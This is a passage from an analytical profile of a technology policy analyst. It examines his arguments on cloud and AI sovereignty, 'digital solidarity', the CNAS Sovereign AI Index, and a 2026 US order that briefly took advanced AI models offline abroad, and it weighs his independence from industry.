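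Cloud Temple, a French provider that competes with the ventures, was more generous. It accepted that they gave customers better security and more control than buying directly from the American companies, but said they would do nothing to develop European technology. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but this is a good answer to Le Maire's comparison with nuclear power, because licences lead to independence only if the buyer learns to build the technology.

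Even ANSSI has mixed views. A month before it qualified S3NS, ANSSI (2025) warned in a joint statement with its German counterpart that dependence on technology from outside Europe put the confidentiality and availability of services at risk.

Grohmann and Costa Barbosa (2025) make a broader criticism in *Sovereignty-as-a-service*, arguing that cloud companies have redefined "sovereignty" to suit themselves. In their view, sovereignty belongs to political communities and includes power over companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google instead present it as a set of technical features that a government can buy, such as encryption and a choice of where to store data. A government that buys them can call itself sovereign while still depending on the companies, and it feels less pressure to regulate them or build alternatives. The paper's example is Brazil, whose government promotes digital sovereignty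 while buying "sovereign" cloud services from Amazon.

Grohmann and Costa Barbosa's best evidence about Google is the Digital Sovereignty Explorer, an online tool that recommends Google Cloud services based on customers' answers about their needs. But they studied how the companies described their programmes on their websites, not how the services worked or what the contracts required, so their evidence is good on marketing but much weaker on control. Their argument also fits the French case less well, since the French state set the conditions and Google had to give up operating the service to meet them.

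The article is also not direct evidence about Chavez's work, because it covers material from 2022 and 2023, and the three programmes it examines began after he had left Google, in July 2022, late 2022 and March 2023. But Google Cloud was already promising French customers a "sovereign" cloud in its October 2021 announcement with Thales, when Chavez led the company's policy work on the subject.

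## Work at CNAS since 2022: digital solidarity and sovereign AI

CNAS (2022) announced on 14 April that Chavez had joined as an adjunct senior fellow, about two months after he left Google Cloud. He was to study how new cloud computing laws and policies affect national security and economic development, a subject close to his team's work at Google.

He has a second think-tank post, probably since 2025, as a non-resident senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which is part of Georgetown University. He sits on the board of the Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that uses US government money to support tools against online censorship and surveillance. He advises corporations and nonprofit organisations, which his CSET biography does not name.

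### The case against closed national clouds

In June 2022 Chavez published *Toward Digital Solidarity*, largely a response to France's Trusted Cloud label. He accepted much of the worry behind digital sovereignty. Governments had learned from the pandemic and the war in Ukraine how badly they could be hurt by relying on others for vaccines or gas. But he objected to shutting out foreign providers as a remedy.

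His objection was partly economic. Local data centres and compulsory partnerships cost money, and European software companies that rent cloud services might end up paying. Chavez cited a KPMG estimate that the European cloud market would be worth €560 billion by 2030, about half of it from software services. He argued that European companies could earn much of the software revenue even if their products ran on Google's or Amazon's machines. This argument is weaker for European companies trying to sell cloud services of their own.

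He also worried about the example France was setting. China and Russia used similar language to justify closing off their internets, and Chavez loosely compared the French ownership rule to China's requirement that foreign cloud companies form joint ventures with local ones.

His alternative, "digital solidarity," meant that open, democratic and rule-bound societies would pursue technological self-determination through partnerships with each other. He made five proposals:

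1. The US and the EU should negotiate an agreement under the CLOUD Act, with limits on American investigators. They should not need to ask a cloud provider for the data of a European government agency or a large, well-known company.
2. Washington should acknowledge Europe's wish for economic growth and make the case that working with American companies would bring it sooner.
3. Both sides should talk candidly about the danger of a cut-off, and make it easier for customers to move their data and programs between providers.
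4. They should align their cloud rules. A provider could then keep its servers in any participating country, not only in France.
5. They should set up a permanent Transatlantic Cloud Partnership, which other democracies could join.

The third proposal was the least substantial, although it dealt with the most important fear. Being able to move data helps a customer who has months to change provider, but not a bank that loses its service overnight because of sanctions. Chavez did not yet ask Washington to promise that this wouldn't happen.

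### The State Department's version

In May 2024 the U.S. State Department made digital solidarity the central idea of its technology diplomacy. A footnote in its *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* credits Chavez as the first to promote the idea.

The department broadened the idea considerably, defining solidarity as a willingness to work together on shared goals, help partners build capacity and give mutual support. Its version covered undersea cables, mobile networks, human rights and aid to victims of cyberattacks, such as a $25 million package for Costa Rica after ransomware disrupted its health care and tax collection. It also gave poorer countries a much larger place than Chavez's essay did, which was mainly about Europe.

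But the strategy was weaker on dependence on the United States. Chavez had wanted competition among providers to keep any country from being locked into a relationship with another. The State Department wanted a variety of "trusted" vendors and worried mainly about suppliers from authoritarian states. It also grouped digital sovereignty with protectionism. The department acknowledged that some close trading partners had threatened to exclude American cloud providers over access to data, but answered that the CLOUD Act already allowed agreements on the subject. Chavez had treated the same complaint as a reason to restrain American investigators.

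An American offer of mutual support does little to reassure governments that see the United States as one of the risks. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes how mistrust of American data governance, including worry about the CLOUD Act, is pushing middle powers towards domestic clouds and open-source models. Grohmann and Costa Barbosa's criticism of "sovereign" cloud products is about companies, but it would also apply here, because a country can receive a great deal of help and still have no power over the provider.

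Chavez tried to carry digital solidarity over to the next administration. Two days after the November 2024 election, he wrote that the strategy built on the Clean Network, a coalition from Donald Trump's first term that tried to protect allied networks through common trust standards. It is unclear whether the State Department formally dropped "digital solidarity," but its officials now use other language. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty a trap that would leave countries with small copies of last year's technology. He proposed "innovation sovereignty," the power to create new things within trusted coalitions.

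Chavez discussed Helberg's argument in *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, published in his newsletter, Consensus Drift. He agreed that few countries could own everything they needed. Helberg favoured Pax Silica, the US-led group of countries in the AI supply chain, and Chavez saw something like digital solidarity in it. His reservation was that one partner controlled the technology the others relied on, and that Helberg had not explained what would make that partner keep its word.

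### From cloud computing to AI

By late 2024 Chavez was applying the same questions to AI. In *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024), he defined sovereign AI as a government policy of having domestic actors develop, deploy and control AI models, infrastructure and data. The term has no agreed definition, and he found that governments often left unclear what they meant by it.

Language and culture were the reasons he found most often. Singapore spent about $52 million on SEA-LION, a family of models for 11 Southeast Asian languages. Taiwan had a more political reason. In 2023, a model that its national academy was testing gave China's date when asked about National Day. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the model's tendency to make things up, and Chavez thought Chinese training data had probably contributed.

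He doubted that such projects could make a country independent. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had spent more than $100 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in six months, while the EU's supercomputing programme, the largest government project he listed, had about $2 billion. Most projects also needed chips from the American company Nvidia. He concluded that governments were "managing dependencies" more than eliminating them. He wanted Washington to steer many of these projects towards solidarity, and proposed an AI Cooperation Forum where allies could share knowledge, invest together and transfer technology.

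In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners got easy access, while most other countries, including 17 of the EU's 27 members, were put in a second tier with tighter limits. Chavez and Matthew Eitel, chief of staff at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), objected in CEPA's *Trump Should Support European AI Allies* to the second-tier placement of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members close to Russia. They wrote that if Trump kept the rule, he should move all four into the top tier and announce the change at the Munich Security Conference.

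They argued that the four countries had already committed to preventing the diversion of technology, and that easier access would encourage them to spend more on AI for defence. They also said the change would help American AI companies, and mentioned investments in the region by Google and Microsoft, both former employers of Chavez. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, agreed that the four would feel slighted, "and bitterly so," but saw a greater danger in how the whole second tier would respond over time. This objection was broader than Chavez and Eitel's, since promoting four allies would have left most countries' status unchanged. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

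### The sovereignty gap

A year later, Chavez (2026) made the broader argument himself in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*. He writes that many other governments are building their own AI partly because they fear that Washington will change its rules, restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. He counted nearly 130 government-backed projects in more than 50 countries by January 2026, up from about 40 in 30 countries in 2024.

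His next premise is that the Trump administration is offering other countries only limited sovereignty over AI. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy promised "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology," delivered through an export programme in which groups of companies sell packages of chips, cloud services and models with government support. A country that bought a package could decide how to configure the system and what rules governed its use, but it would still depend on the United States for advanced chips and the best models. The administration had not guaranteed continued access or given buyers a right to keep operating if American policy changed.

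If both premises are right, the offer meets only part of the demand, and Chavez calls the unmet part the "sovereignty gap". He accepts that the gap would exist under any president because America supplies so much of the technology. But he argues that its size depends on trust, and that tariff disputes and tensions with allies have widened it. He expects many countries to buy American packages and keep building alternatives.

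His remedy is what he calls an assurance layer. Contracts would specify when Washington could suspend service and let customers leave with working systems. Countries with the ability would help produce parts of the technology, which would give them some leverage. He is less hopeful about American legal demands for data. Encryption does not remove the legal power to make them, so he thinks the strongest protection is to give the most sensitive work to an operator under domestic control.

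Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House office, made a fuller case at a summit in Delhi that week. He said American companies would build the infrastructure and "it's yours," and that countries waiting to build everything themselves would fall behind. In *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, published in Consensus Drift, Chavez agreed about the risk of delay. He interpreted the promise of ownership as covering where the machines are located and who runs them, since the owner would still need American permission for new chips. He also doubted that American cloud companies would want to hand over infrastructure, because they make most of their money from renting out services.

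The first premise most needs evidence, and the project count supports it only loosely. Chavez's Delhi post put the 2024 figure at about 50 projects, not 40, which would mean growth of about two and a half times instead of more than three. A larger problem is that a government can fund a national model to preserve its language or attract investment without worrying about Washington.

### Counting sovereign AI projects

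CNAS published a fuller count in April 2026, by Chavez and two colleagues, Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon. The methodology for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets three tests for including a project:

- **Government support.** There must be a document, such as a law, contract or official strategy, and a real contribution of money or resources. A minister's endorsement is not enough.
- **Sovereign intent.** The government must explicitly treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset for national security, the economy, or culture and language.
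- **Substance.** The project must provide computing power, a model or a dataset. If the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If it isn't, the researchers judge the scale from other evidence.

To count in the index, computing infrastructure must be in the country or its region, and projects must date from 1 December 2022 or later, just after the release of ChatGPT. Older facilities count if they have had AI upgrades since then. The index leaves out the United States and China, regulation without investment, and routine purchases of commercial AI services.

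None of the tests requires a project to reduce dependence on America. The index includes Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud", although the American company Oracle operates it with Nvidia chips. The researchers kept the thresholds low to keep poorer countries in the data, so a $250,000 dataset adds as much to the total as Abu Dhabi's cloud. Announced projects also count, though some may never open.

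The first edition had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions as of January 2026, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The August update, CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), by the same three people, reported 184 projects in 67 countries. It counted 41 new projects in the first half of the year, which would bring the total to only 180, so the researchers probably also added a few older ones. Growth was uneven, as 40% of the countries had only one project and there were fewer new projects than the 51 in late 2025.

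The index is better evidence of continuing dependence than of hedging. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, more than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, which fits Chavez's argument, though some governments may not have named their suppliers.

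### Would American guarantees be enough?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that day. The order gave other countries a practical reason to worry. It reportedly affected Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models.

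Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored worldwide access to Fable (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The administration had cited security concerns. Chavez thought its main aim might have been to take the models offline, regardless of who was using them.

The reason made little difference to allies. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* found that the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch," which strengthened the case for sovereign AI. The episode therefore supports Chavez's claim that continued access is the crucial question. The August index's data ends in June, so it cannot show whether the episode changed what governments built.

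The order poses more of a problem for Chavez's remedy. Consensus Drift asks for assurances that would outlast elections, but adds that they would not be a guarantee, since the United States should not have to supply a country that becomes an adversary. Britain had not become an adversary, so its researchers should have kept their access under such a narrow exception. But a government that believes a model is dangerous is unlikely to give up its power to withdraw it from everyone. A reader replied to Chavez's post that partners would notice the exception for adversaries, and that depending on several suppliers might be the real protection.

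Contracts could still help in less extreme cases. Notice periods and limits on suspension would make it harder to use access as a bargaining tool in a trade dispute, and a right to keep running installed systems would give customers time. Governments that think of sovereignty as protection from disruption might accept such terms, though Chavez says that those that want to be beyond Washington's reach would not.

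Their alternatives have limits too. According to the index, all the national models built from scratch were far behind the best ones. They can still be good enough for a particular job. A Swiss canton adapted the national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and it did this better than one of Meta's models. Countries can also download open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and no supplier can switch off a copy they already have. China's Kimi K3 took first place from Fable on a coding leaderboard within a day of its release in July. But The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) noted reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, so future versions might not be available.

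CNAS discussed that risk in a commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. Chilukuri is its only listed author, so it is not evidence of Chavez's views.

### His independence from industry

The author notes with Chavez's 2024 and 2026 Lawfare essays and the CEPA article disclose his past work at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft. The current note with *Toward Digital Solidarity* does too, but it has been updated since 2022, so it doesn't show what the first readers were told.

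He discloses less about his current work. In his newsletter's conflict-of-interest statement, he mentions advisory roles with "several organizations" but doesn't name them. He writes that, unless he states otherwise, none of them pays him for the views he publishes or instructs him on what to say, though a publisher or event organiser may pay an honorarium. This covers payment for particular articles, but readers can't tell whether he also advises a company that would gain from his recommendations.

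The arguments in his 2022 essay overlap most with his former employer's interests. Four months after leaving Google Cloud, he criticised French rules that restricted it and proposed changes that would have made it easier for American providers to operate in Europe. But he also asked for easier switching between providers, which benefits smaller rivals, and for limits on US investigators, which European customers wanted too.

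His later work is less favourable to American companies. In 2024 he still presented solidarity as an alternative to sovereign AI. By 2026 he accepted sovereignty as a legitimate aim and advised countries worried about American legal demands to keep their most sensitive work with domestic operators. He and his co-authors wrote in August that full adoption of American AI abroad was "neither realistic nor wise" as a goal. But he also wrote that some European sovereignty rules were disguised trade barriers, and that the export programme could slow business in markets such as India, where American cloud companies were already expanding.

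Throughout this work, he has wanted other countries to keep using American technology, on terms that have become more favourable to them. Google would probably like that conclusion, but so would many American foreign policy specialists who have never worked for a technology company. The overlap with Google's likely view is a reason to check his evidence, much of which is public, including the index's project list and inclusion rules. Readers cannot check his current interests in the same way without the names of his corporate clients.
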